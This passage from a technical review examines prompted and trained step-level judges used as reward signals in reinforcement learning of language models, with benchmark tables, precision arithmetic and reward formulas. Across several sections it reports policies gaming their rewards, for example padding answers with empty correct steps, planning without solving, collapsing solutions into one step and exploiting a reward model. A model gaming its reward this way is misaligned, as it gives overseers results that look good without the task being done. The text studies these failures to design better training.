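|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | | |
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6 | 90.9 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 28.2 | 90.5 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
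| **Trained** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.8 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.2 | 83.0 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8 | 86.1 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 14.0 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.2 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

These figures date from December 2024, when the best prompted models were well ahead of the downloadable step reward models, especially on hard problems. A month later, the same group at Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose 7-billion-parameter version beat every open prompted model in the comparison, including some ten times its size. To train it, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the finished-answer method agreed on where the first error was. The trained model scored 73.5, while the judge that had helped to label its data scored 61.2. But o1-mini, a prompted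 model that reasons at length before it answers, still scored higher than all of them.

The comparison was not quite even, because it used a majority vote over eight replies per solution for each open prompted model but only one reply per solution for GPT-4o and o1-mini.

The F1 score alone is not enough to choose a judge. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have almost the same F1 score on Omni-MATH, but GPT-4o reported errors in about a third of the flawless solutions and Qwen in only one in eleven. However, Qwen missed or misplaced more of the real errors. If their judgments were used as penalties in training, GPT-4o would penalize much more good work.

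Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also one of the two judges in CAPO. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, it found the first error in 46.3% of faulty solutions and passed 93.1% of error-free ones, so many errors in CAPO's training runs probably went unpenalized. Xie and colleagues call their other judge Llama-3-70B-Instruct. That model averaged an F1 of 29.1 on *ProcessBench*, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averaged 52.7, so an existing benchmark score is of little use without knowing the exact version of the model.

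Solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step are worth testing separately, because the outcome reward is misleading for them and only the judge can correct it. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained models on the 521 such solutions in the benchmark. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the error in 14.7% of the Omni-MATH cases, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found it in 56.0%.

Newer scores are scarce. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported a method that improved on an ordinary supervised step reward model by 9.2%. The method also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part, but was still weaker overall than that older model, which had far more labelled steps to learn from. For prompted judges, Fan and colleagues ran DM-PRM's decision model and Claude Sonnet 5 on samples from *ProcessBench*, MR-Ben, BIG-Bench Mistake and Who&When. They published the cost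 and duration of the judgments, but not their accuracy.

Current prompted models very likely score well above the ones in the table. Liu and colleagues find that a prompted judge's accuracy is closely related to how well the underlying model reasons, and models have become much better at mathematics since early 2025. They also warn that accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how useful a reward model is in practice. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on human labels scored 56.5 on *ProcessBench*, while one trained on labels from finished answers scored 40.1. But the second model did slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions (65.9% correct answers against 64.9%), a task that is scored on the final answer and so does not require finding the wrong steps.

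### Why rare errors make false alarms costly

Errors are much more common in benchmarks than in a typical training run with a competent policy. About 65% of the solutions in *ProcessBench* contain an error. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 steps, of which 5% are wrong. The judge catches 90% of the wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 45 of the 50 wrong steps and 95 of the 950 correct steps. Only 45 of the 140 flagged steps are wrong, a precision of 32%. In general, if p is the share of steps that are wrong:

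precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. Precision also falls as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same, because fewer steps are wrong. When only 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, this judge flags 9 of them along with 99 correct steps, so its precision is 8%.

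Several replies with a vote can help. The next table assumes four replies whose mistakes are independent of one another.

| Replies needed to flag a step | Wrong steps flagged, of 50 | Correct steps flagged, of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply in total | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| At least 1 of 4 | 50 | 327 | 13% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 47 | 4 | 93% |
| All 4 | 33 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

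Requiring all four replies to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but recall falls to 66% (0.9⁴). Requiring three of the four looks like the best compromise here. CAPO's majority rule requires only two, and half of the steps it flags as wrong would actually be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a strong judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 92.6% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, which averaged 8.7 steps. That works out to a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% per step if the false alarms were spread evenly. But it found the first error in only 38.7% of the faulty solutions. If 5% of steps were wrong, these rates would give a precision of roughly 70%, and the judge's main weakness would be missing errors.

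### Mistakes that repeat

Voting helps less in practice because it removes only the mistakes that vary between replies, and a real judge's mistakes are correlated. All four replies come from the same model, given the same request about the same step. If the judge misapplies the instruction about inherited errors, for instance, it may well penalize the same correct step in all four.

Suppose that half of the false alarms in the example fall on steps that the judge misreads every time. There are about 48 such steps, and all four replies flag them. The unanimous rule removes almost all the other false alarms. The judge then flags 33 wrong steps and 48 correct ones, so the precision is 41% instead of 99.7%. Using eight replies would lower the precision to 31%, because the repeated false alarms remain while the judge misses more of the wrong steps. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms repeat,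 the precision with four replies is 77%.

Developers can check whether a judge's replies share the same mistakes by comparing the false-alarm rates of single replies and of the vote on labelled steps. If single replies have a rate of 10% and their errors are independent, a unanimous vote of four should have a rate of 0.01%. If the vote's measured rate is 5% instead, more replies will not solve the problem, but a clearer prompt or a second model that makes different mistakes might.

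Xie and colleagues tested the effect of the number of replies only through training. With the unanimous rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 33.2 on general reasoning tests with two replies per solution, 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight. They attribute the improvement to more accurate judgments. But under this rule, each extra reply can only remove penalties, so the policy may have improved because there were fewer penalties. Testing the judge on labelled steps would have shown whether the remaining penalties were also more accurate.

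### Testing the wording and the reference answer

Comparing two versions of a request takes far less time on labelled steps than in training. Fan and colleagues used labelled steps to compare four wordings of the request for the shopping agent in DM-PRM. They scripted episodes with known right and wrong steps, such as choosing the requested colour or a different one. The wording they chose separated right steps from wrong ones better than their first wording did for every kind of action. It added instructions on how to use the episode's result and when browsing counts as progress. Before this test, they had already used the first wording in four pilot training runs.

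The judge for household tasks used one question, tested on 240 episodes that mixed expert and random actions. Picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and picking up another object scored 0.07. A first visit to a place scored 0.44, a return visit 0.17, and looking around or checking the inventory 0.10. This order is sensible, but a threshold of 0.5 could have marked many useful first visits as failures. Scores were similar on the untrained policy's own rollouts, where first visits averaged 0.48 and return visits 0.14.

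CAPO's test of the reference answer shows that a training result can reveal little about a judge. The policy's overall mean differed by only 0.1 points with and without the reference solution. The largest difference on any one benchmark was 1.7 points, on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. A run in the main experiments appears to have the same setup as the version with the reference, but it averaged 41.2 on general reasoning, compared with 42.9 in this test. If two similar runs can differ by 1.7 points, a difference of 0.1 is too small to show which request is better.

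The test also does not establish that the reference makes no difference to the judge's accuracy, because Xie and colleagues measured the policy after training and did not compare the judgments with labels. Without references, the annotators of *ProcessBench* hesitated over hard problems, which made their work slower and less accurate. The benchmark's makers therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step anyway.

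### A test on the policy's own rollouts

A public benchmark can rule out a very poor judge, but the policy's steps may be shorter or clumsier than the benchmark's, or wrong in different ways. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of testing a judge on a policy's own output. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared short factual answers with a reference, which is easier than judging steps. People labelled 200 answers, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after, split evenly across two datasets and two model families.

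The judge agreed with the people on 89% of the answers from before training and 95% of those from after. Its only mistakes were rejecting correct answers. It rejected 11 of 56 from before training and 5 of 64 from after. It accepted none of the 80 wrong answers, though with so few cases, the true rate of accepting them could still be almost 4%. Five other judges also accepted no wrong answers, but they each rejected between 9 and 32 correct ones.

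The same approach works for steps:

1. **Collect rollouts.** Draw them from the starting policy on the training tasks, and split them with the software that the training run will use. Set aside a random sample to estimate how many steps are wrong. Then add extra failed rollouts, and successful ones on hard problems, so that there are enough errors to count.

2. **Label the steps.** Two people should work independently, with the same definition of a wrong step as in the request and without seeing the judge's replies. A third settles disagreements. If the people themselves often disagree, the definition needs work before the judge does. For agents, scripted episodes can supply some of the labels.

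3. **Label enough errors.** With 200 wrong steps, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of about six points either way. At an error rate of 5%, a purely random sample would need about 4,000 steps to contain that many. The real margin is somewhat wider because steps from the same rollout tend to be right or wrong together.

4. **Tune on one half.** Use it to choose the wording, the threshold, the number of replies and the voting rule. Keep all the steps of a problem in the same half, or the test will include problems that the developers have already tuned for.

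5. **Measure on the other half.** Run the complete request, including the token limit and the code that reads the replies, and count unreadable replies separately. Calculate recall and the false-alarm rate for failed and successful rollouts separately, then weight them by how common each kind of step is in the random sample. Compare the result with the baseline that flags every step of a failed rollout.

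6. **Read the mistakes.** Sort them by how many replies made the same one. False alarms that appear in every reply often have a common cause, such as an unusual but valid method or a numbering fault, and a sentence in the request may fix them. After any such change, the final numbers need fresh labelled steps.

7. **Repeat the test during training.** The policy will make fewer errors and different ones, and it may learn to write steps that the judge wrongly accepts. A new sample of labelled steps from a later checkpoint shows whether the old error rates still hold.

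## Turning judgments into a training signal

The judge outputs quotations, step numbers or probabilities, which must be converted into the single number, Ψ, that the update rule in the first section uses for each token. The conversion determines how much a step reward counts relative to the outcome reward, which baseline to subtract, and whether a step also gets credit for what comes after it. A poor conversion can produce a bad training signal even when the judge is good, and in one pilot run it trained a shopping agent to stop buying things.

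### RELC: a payment for every marked token

RELC gives each token this reward:

token reward = α₁ × outcome reward (last token only) + α₂ × m

m is +1 for a token in a passage that the judge marked as good, −1 for one in a passage it marked as bad, and 0 for all others. In the sentiment task, Cao and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0.2. PPO then counts all the rewards from a token to the end towards that token.

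For example, the sentiment classifier might give the continuation "The cast was great but the story was dull" an outcome reward of −2. If the judge marks "great" as positive and "dull" as negative, "great" gets +0.2 and "dull" gets −0.2 plus the outcome reward, or −2.2. If each word is one token, the rewards from any of the first four words to the end add up to −2.0, and those from any of the last five add up to −2.2. The words "the story was" share the penalty for "dull" because they come before it.

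Over a whole continuation, the rewards add up to:

α₁ × outcome reward + α₂ × (tokens marked good − tokens marked bad)

This formula scores each token rather than each judgment, so longer passages of praise receive larger rewards. "Great" receives 0.2, while "one of the greatest films I have ever seen" receives 1.8, although each is a single favourable judgment. Penalties also grow with the length of the quotation, from 0.4 for "the worst" to 1.2 for "one of the worst horror films". The judge is prompted to quote the shortest possible phrase, which helps, and the 20-token limit on a continuation caps the possible gain at 4. A more reliable fix would be to apply α₂ once per passage, on its last token.

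The right α₂ also depends on the scale of the outcome reward. In the detoxification task, the outcome reward is 1 minus a toxicity score, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The paper's text gives α₂ as 0.5 for this task, but its table of settings gives 0.2. If each toxic token counts as −1, two of them offset the outcome reward's full range when α₂ is 0.5, and five do when it is 0.2. For summaries, the text gives 0.1 and the table gives 0.2.

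To test whether it matters which tokens get the step rewards, Cao and colleagues also rewarded tokens at random, keeping the share the same as the judge would have marked. This did not improve learning, so the benefit came from the judge's choice of tokens and not from the extra reward itself.

### CAPO: a deduction for wrong steps

CAPO starts from the outcome (1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one) and deducts a penalty from the tokens of wrong steps:

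token reward = C × outcome − P × (1 in a wrong step, otherwise 0)

With C = 2 and P = 1, the settings that Xie and colleagues recommend, there are four possible rewards:

| | Token in a correct step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

CAPO then takes each token's reward, subtracts the mean over all tokens in the group, and divides by the standard deviation. The next table shows the results for the four rollouts about pens from the first section, assuming that all steps have the same number of tokens and the judge makes no mistakes. The mean reward is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 1.19.

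| Tokens | Reward | CAPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps of rollouts 1 and 2 | +2 | +0.91 | +1 |
| "10% of 8 is 0.08" in rollout 2 | +1 | +0.07 | +1 |
| Correct steps of rollouts 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.77 | −1 |
| Wrong steps of rollouts 3 and 4 | −1 | −1.61 | −1 |

CAPO separates good steps from bad ones within each rollout, but the outcome still determines most of the advantage. CAPO therefore penalizes the correct steps of the failed rollouts and slightly reinforces the false statement in rollout 2.

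Whether CAPO discourages such a harmless mistake depends on the rest of the group. If s is the share of tokens in successful rollouts and q is the share in wrong steps, the group's mean reward is 2s − q. The false statement has a reward of 1, so its advantage is negative only if 2s − q is greater than 1. This requires more than half of the tokens to come from successful rollouts, so on problems that the policy mostly fails, CAPO reinforces the mistakes in its few correct answers.

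If all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, the outcome cancels out and only the penalties matter:

advantage in a wrong step = −√((1 − q) / q)

advantage in a correct step = +√(q / (1 − q))

If 10% of the tokens are in wrong steps, these come to −3 and +0.33. If 1% are, they come to −9.9 and +0.10. The penalty for each flagged step grows as flagged steps become rarer, because the standard deviation in the denominator shrinks. The previous section showed that false alarms also make up a growing share of flagged steps as errors become rarer. A single false alarm in a group of flawless solutions can therefore produce one of the largest penalties in the batch. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation would prevent this.

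### DM-PRM: a credit on top of the advantage

DM-PRM has such a limit. Fan and colleagues first let the underlying method, such as GRPO, calculate its advantage A as usual. They then add a credit for each step:

new advantage = A + w × (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

p is the judge's probability that the step made progress, and w is a weight. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of the eight rollouts for the same task.

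The scores in the next table are averages for four kinds of action by the untrained household agent. If a group consisted of just these four steps, μ would be 0.25 and σ 0.18. The last three columns show the new advantage for w = 1, first when every rollout in the group fails (A = 0), then when half of them succeed (A = −1 for failed rollouts and +1 for successful ones).

| Action | p | All rollouts fail | Failed rollout, half succeed | Successful rollout, half succeed |
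|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to a new place | 0.48 | +1.28 | +0.28 | +2.28 |
| Looks around | 0.09 | −0.89 | −1.89 | +0.11 |
| Picks up an object | 0.37 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +1.67 |
| Does something with no effect | 0.06 | −1.06 | −2.06 | −0.06 |

When every rollout fails, GRPO learns nothing about the task, but the credit still encourages the agent to explore and pick things up.

The lower limit of 0.1 on σ matters when the judge's scores barely differ between steps. With scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, σ is only 0.007. Dividing by it would give the first and last steps credits of −1.41 and +1.41 for a meaningless difference. With the limit, they get −0.1 and +0.1.

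Adding the credit after normalization also makes w easier to interpret. Both terms have a typical size of about 1, so w = 0.3 has roughly the same effect on every task, whereas RELC's α₂ has to be chosen to suit the scale of the outcome reward.

### Should later steps count towards earlier ones?

In CAPO and DM-PRM, a step reward affects only the tokens of its own step. In RELC, it also counts towards everything before it. A further option is to judge a solution by its worst step. Suppose the four steps of the sample attempt in the second section, where step 3 is wrong, have rewards of +0.6, +0.5, −0.8 and +0.3. Before any baseline, the three rules give:

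| Step | Own reward only | Sum of own and later rewards | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Summing rewards over later steps makes sense if an early step can cause a later one to fail. A clumsy method may be correct but lead to a calculation that the policy cannot manage, and only a sum would discourage the method. But if the judge already takes later events into account, summing counts them twice. For example, DM-PRM's shopping question credits a search only if the agent then opened a product from the results.

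A sum also grows with the number of steps. Ten steps scored +0.5 each add up to 5, while five add up to 2.5, so the policy can raise its reward by adding steps that look good. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step rewards from a model trained on PRM800K. That model gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to faulty attempts to carry out the plan. With summed rewards, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

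Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get 0. Extra good steps can no longer raise the total. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual sum but first multiply each step's reward r by a weight:

weight = exp(−r / T) / (sum of exp(−r / T) over all steps)

At T = 0.1, the setting used in the experiments, the worst step in the example gets almost all the weight, so the sum nearly equals the minimum. With this weighting, training remained stable for over 200 steps. The policy still exploited the reward model at step 270 when training used no reference answers, but this did not happen when a tenth of the problems had them. These experiments used a trained step reward model, but the arithmetic is the same for a prompted judge's scores.

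The minimum favors solutions with fewer steps, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. The baseline can strengthen this bias. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting, at every step, the average step reward of the other rollouts. Suppose two rollouts both have a total of 0.6, one over two steps and the other over six. Their averages per step are 0.3 and 0.1. From its first step, the short rollout gets 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = +0.4, and the long one gets 0.6 − 6 × 0.3 = −1.2. The policy learned to write its entire solution as one step, which left no separate steps to judge. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by dividing the baseline by the maximum length of an answer instead of the actual number of steps.

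*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) needs only the position of the first wrong step. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 at its end. A failed answer earns a smaller reward, α, at the end of the last step before its first error, and this reward also counts for all earlier tokens. The method then subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because that division can produce extreme values. With α = 0.5, the correct opening of rollout 3 in the pens example gets −0.08 and its wrong last step gets −0.58. For more capable policies, the method raises negative values for a correct opening to 0, so that these steps are not penalized for the later error. It does not penalize the false statement in rollout 2, because it uses step judgments only when the final answer is wrong.

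Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed rollouts and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also looked at 30 competition problems from AIME 2025. On eight problems where all 32 attempts had failed, the policy found the correct answer at least once when it continued from a correct opening. But they allowed 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, so some of these successes may just be due to the extra attempts.

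They compare their method with two simpler ones that combine all the judgments into a single reward per rollout. One mixes the average step score with the outcome, and the other gives failed answers partial credit based on how many steps came before the first error. Both work with GRPO unchanged and can rank pens rollout 3 above rollout 4, even if every rollout in the group fails. But all tokens in a rollout still share one advantage, so training treats the correct steps of rollout 3 the same as its wrong one.

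### How the baseline taught an agent not to buy

The planning policy in *Stop Summation* avoided the steps it was bad at, even though it needed them to finish the task. Fan and colleagues didn't sum any rewards, but their shopping agent had the same problem because of the baseline μ.

An untrained agent is usually right to search but often buys the wrong product. The judge therefore gave searches high scores and purchases low ones, and each score was reasonable. But DM-PRM's formula compares every step with the average of all steps. Purchases scored below that average overall, so training made them less likely. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations. An agent must buy something to succeed, so the step credit counteracted the outcome reward.

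The problem was already visible in the scores of the first iteration, before any update:

| Household action | Mean score | Shopping action | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lamp | 0.45 | Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Open something | 0.40 | Search | 0.46 |
| Take an object | 0.37 | Open a product | 0.25 |
| Put an object somewhere | 0.37 | Turn a page | 0.24 |
| Heat, cool or clean | 0.35 | Select an option | 0.18 |
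| Go to a place | 0.26 | Open a sub-page | 0.13 |
| Close something | 0.12 | Buy | 0.08 |
| Look or examine | 0.09 | No effect | 0.06 |
| No effect | 0.06 | | |
| **All steps** | **0.15** | **All steps** | **0.20** |

Developers can check the scores by running the untrained policy for one batch of rollouts, scoring each step, and averaging the scores for each kind of action. They then compare the actions the task requires with the overall mean. In the household environment, all the required actions score above the mean, so the credit pushes the agent towards them. In the shop, selecting an option and buying score below the mean.

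Fan and colleagues solved this by replacing μ with the group's mean score for the same kind of action. Suppose a group contains two searches, scored 0.60 and 0.40, and two purchases, scored 0.22 and 0.02. Both columns use the standard deviation of all four scores, which is 0.21.

| Step | Score | Credit against all steps | Credit against the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search | 0.60 | +1.35 | +0.47 |
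| Worse search | 0.40 | +0.42 | −0.47 |
| Better purchase | 0.22 | −0.42 | +0.47 |
| Worse purchase | 0.02 | −1.35 | −0.47 |

The original formula discourages even the better purchase, whereas the new one encourages it and no longer favours searching over buying. Purchases did not fall in a pilot run with this baseline.

Fan and colleagues count a click that has no effect as the most common kind of action on the page where it occurs. On a results page, for example, they compare it with opening a product. If these clicks formed their own kind, their credits would average zero and the agent would have no reason to stop making them.

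This baseline also leaves the choice between kinds of action to the outcome reward, which provides no signal when every rollout fails. In the household environment, it would remove a useful incentive to explore rather than look around. If a kind of action occurs only once in a group, its score equals the mean for that kind, so its credit is 0.

The check is worth repeating during training. By iteration 17 of one household run, the agent had almost stopped looking around, and the mean score across all steps had risen from 0.15 to 0.28. The score for putting an object somewhere had fallen from 0.37 to 0.33, so its lead over the mean had shrunk from 0.22 to 0.05. An action that the task requires was therefore close to losing its positive credit.

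### Why step rewards can change the goal

The shopping agent learned to do something that the outcome reward would never have favoured. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards rule this out. The answer is potential-based shaping, which the first section introduced. With Φ for the fixed score of a situation, its *potential*, the formula is:

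extra reward = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

γ is the discount, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Suppose Φ is 0.3 at the start of a problem, rises to 0.5 and 0.6 after two good steps, drops to 0.1 after a mistake, and is 0 at the end by convention. The extra rewards are +0.2, +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to −0.3. Any other solution to the same problem also gets −0.3 in total, so the ranking of solutions and the best policy stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy the best one, unless something more is known about the environment.

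None of the three systems meets this condition. Under RELC with α₂ = 0.2, a continuation with an outcome reward of 1.0 and one word marked as good totals 1.2, while one with an outcome reward of 0.5 and six such words totals 1.7. Fan and colleagues state that DM-PRM's credit is not potential-based and can change what the policy converges to. They argue that it stays aligned with the task because the judge gives low scores to repeated and useless steps, but that alignment depends on the judge and, as in the shop example, on the baseline.

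CAPO deliberately changes the ranking to favor correct answers with sound reasoning over those that are correct despite a mistake. It still offers a weaker guarantee. As long as C is greater than P, every token of a correct answer gets a higher reward than any token of a wrong one, so even a judge that got every step wrong could not rank a wrong answer above a correct one. With C = 2 and P = 1, the lowest reward in a correct answer is +1 and the highest in a wrong answer is 0.

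A prompted judge could supply a potential if asked after each step how promising the situation looks, without seeing what comes next. But if later rewards count in full, potential-based rewards leave the average gradient unchanged. The extra rewards from any step to the end add up to −Φ(before the step), which does not depend on what the policy does next and so acts as another baseline. On a task that the policy never solves, the average gradient from the outcome is zero, and adding potential-based rewards keeps it at zero.

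Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for methods that learn a value for each action. Giving such a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its starting values, so the potential changes where learning starts without changing the goal.

Developers can instead credit each step only with its own change in potential. This produces a signal even when every rollout fails, but the guarantee no longer holds, and a bad estimate of Φ can reinforce the wrong steps. Step rewards can't train the policy on tasks it always fails without this risk.

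### How much weight to give the judge

These step rewards can change the goal, so their weight affects the result of training as well as its speed. Xie and colleagues varied CAPO's penalty P for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, with C fixed at 2. The averages below cover the three mathematics benchmarks shown, and the first row is plain GRPO.

| P | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Average |
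|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 48.9 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| 0.1 | 47.8 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 47.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 17.5 | 19.9 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 46.8 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 26.2 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that P should be smaller than C. The results for P = 0.1, 1 and 2 are too close to confirm this, given how much similar CAPO runs can differ, and P = 2 did best on MATH-500. The clearest result is that P = 5 did worse than no penalty. In that run, responses became longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write long series of simple, correct steps that did not lead to the answer.

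This can happen because the formula gives correct steps in failed answers a reward of 0, so training encourages them whenever the group mean is below 0. Suppose 30% of a group's tokens are in successful answers and 20% are in wrong steps. With P = 1, the mean is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, so training discourages correct steps in failed answers. With P = 5, the mean is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so training encourages them, including any padding. Longer answers also appeared in CAPO runs where accuracy improved, so they are not a bad sign in themselves.

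For DM-PRM, Fan and colleagues chose a weight of w = 0.3 in the shop after short pilot runs. At w = 1, the credit dominated the updates, and the agent was slow to learn to buy even with the corrected baseline. In the household environment they used w = 1 without tuning it, then tried w = 0.3 in a single run. The agent trained with w = 0.3 solved fewer validation episodes at iteration 10 (22.7% against 35.9%) but more by iteration 60 (78.1% against 71.1%).

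This suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it later. Xie and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from CAPO, arguing that step rewards matter most late in training, when many rollouts have the same outcome and differ only in their reasoning. Early on, a weak policy can produce correct steps without getting any closer to an answer.

The two views may fit different situations. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy already solved almost half of the MATH-500 problems, so it could learn a lot from the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues' agents solved fewer than one task in ten, and most groups of attempts contained no success. Their judge also assessed progress, and empty steps are less likely to earn a reward for progress than for correctness. The judge's reward may therefore need a high weight while a policy rarely succeeds and a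 low one once it succeeds often, but neither team tested changing the weight during training.

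## What training with prompted step rewards has achieved

RELC, CAPO and DM-PRM all scored higher than similar training with outcome rewards alone. The gains in their main experiments range from about two points in mathematics to almost thirty on household tasks. Some gains are less reliable than others because they depend on a weak baseline or a small test set, or because the same program supplied both the reward and the test score. In the controls, several policies that received dense rewards from another source gained nothing extra or got worse.

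### Sentiment, toxicity and summaries

In the sentiment task, Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They tested it on openings from ordinary web pages, including 2,500 that tend to lead to negative text. The RELC policy continued these positively 59.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO with only the outcome reward and 46.6% for Quark, the best of the other methods. On 5,000 neutral openings, all three scored between 94% and 96%, which left little room for improvement. The test used a different sentiment classifier from the one that supplied the reward, so the policy probably didn't just learn the quirks of the training classifier.

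In the detoxification task, the policy continued 10,000 harmless openings 25 times each. Perspective, an online service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, provided both the outcome reward and the test scores.

| Policy | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Average score of the most toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 52.0% | 0.527 |
| GPT-2 Large, PPO | 4.4% | 0.218 |
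| GPT-2 Large, Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 Large, RELC with GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.7% | 0.133 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted with three examples | 32.5% | 0.426 |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 12.5% | 0.276 |
| Llama 2 7B, RELC with itself as judge | 3.7% | 0.176 |

The RELC policy's text also stayed more fluent than PPO's. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, was 11.7, compared with 14.3 for PPO and 11.3 for the untrained model.

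For GPT-2, the PPO and Quark figures in both tasks come from earlier papers, so different training settings may explain part of the gap. But RELC also learned faster than PPO in Cao and colleagues' training curves. The Llama 2 comparison is more direct because they ran PPO themselves. In that comparison, the judge was a frozen copy of Llama 2, so the policy was not simply learning from a better model. Putting a definition of toxic language and some examples into the policy's prompt worked far less well than training. Llama 2 was apparently better at recognizing toxic phrases than at avoiding them, and RELC made use of that difference.

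Training on the judge's rewards alone, without the outcome reward, also beat PPO. Randomly placed rewards did not help, as the previous section described.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the different measures disagree:

| Training of GPT-2 Large | Preference score | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.34 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| PPO | 3.25 | 30.8 | 22.1 |
| RELC | 3.88 | 29.3 | 20.2 |

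ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. The preference score comes from a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, and the outcome reward also came from a model of this kind. The higher score therefore shows that RELC was better at maximizing its reward, but not that people would prefer its summaries. Cao and colleagues point out that ROUGE is a poor guide to human preferences. That is a fair reason not to worry much about its decline, but the policy may still have been exploiting the reward model.

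Five human raters provided the independent evidence by assessing summaries of 200 posts for coverage, coherence and factuality. They rated RELC above both other methods on all three, most clearly on factuality. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 to 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Cao and colleagues show the ratings only in a chart, so the exact size of the lead is unknown.

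They also report that when they used ROUGE-1 as the outcome reward for the smaller GPT-2 Medium, the judge's rewards did not noticeably speed up learning as measured by ROUGE-1, but the preference score rose much faster. The judge's rewards were pushing the policy towards a standard of summary quality that differed from the outcome reward. This is useful if the outcome reward is only a crude proxy for quality, but unhelpful if it is the actual goal.

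### Mathematics

Xie and colleagues tested CAPO on four policies. They first fine-tuned the two Qwen base models on 860,000 worked solutions, while the two Llama models were already trained to follow instructions. They then trained the two smaller policies on 7,500 problems and the two larger ones on 9,800 harder problems.

The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. In the fourth column, the reward combined the judge's verdict on each whole answer with the automatic check of the final answer. The last three columns show versions of CAPO.

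| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Judge on whole answers | Steps, one reply | Steps, all four replies agree | Steps, at least two of four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

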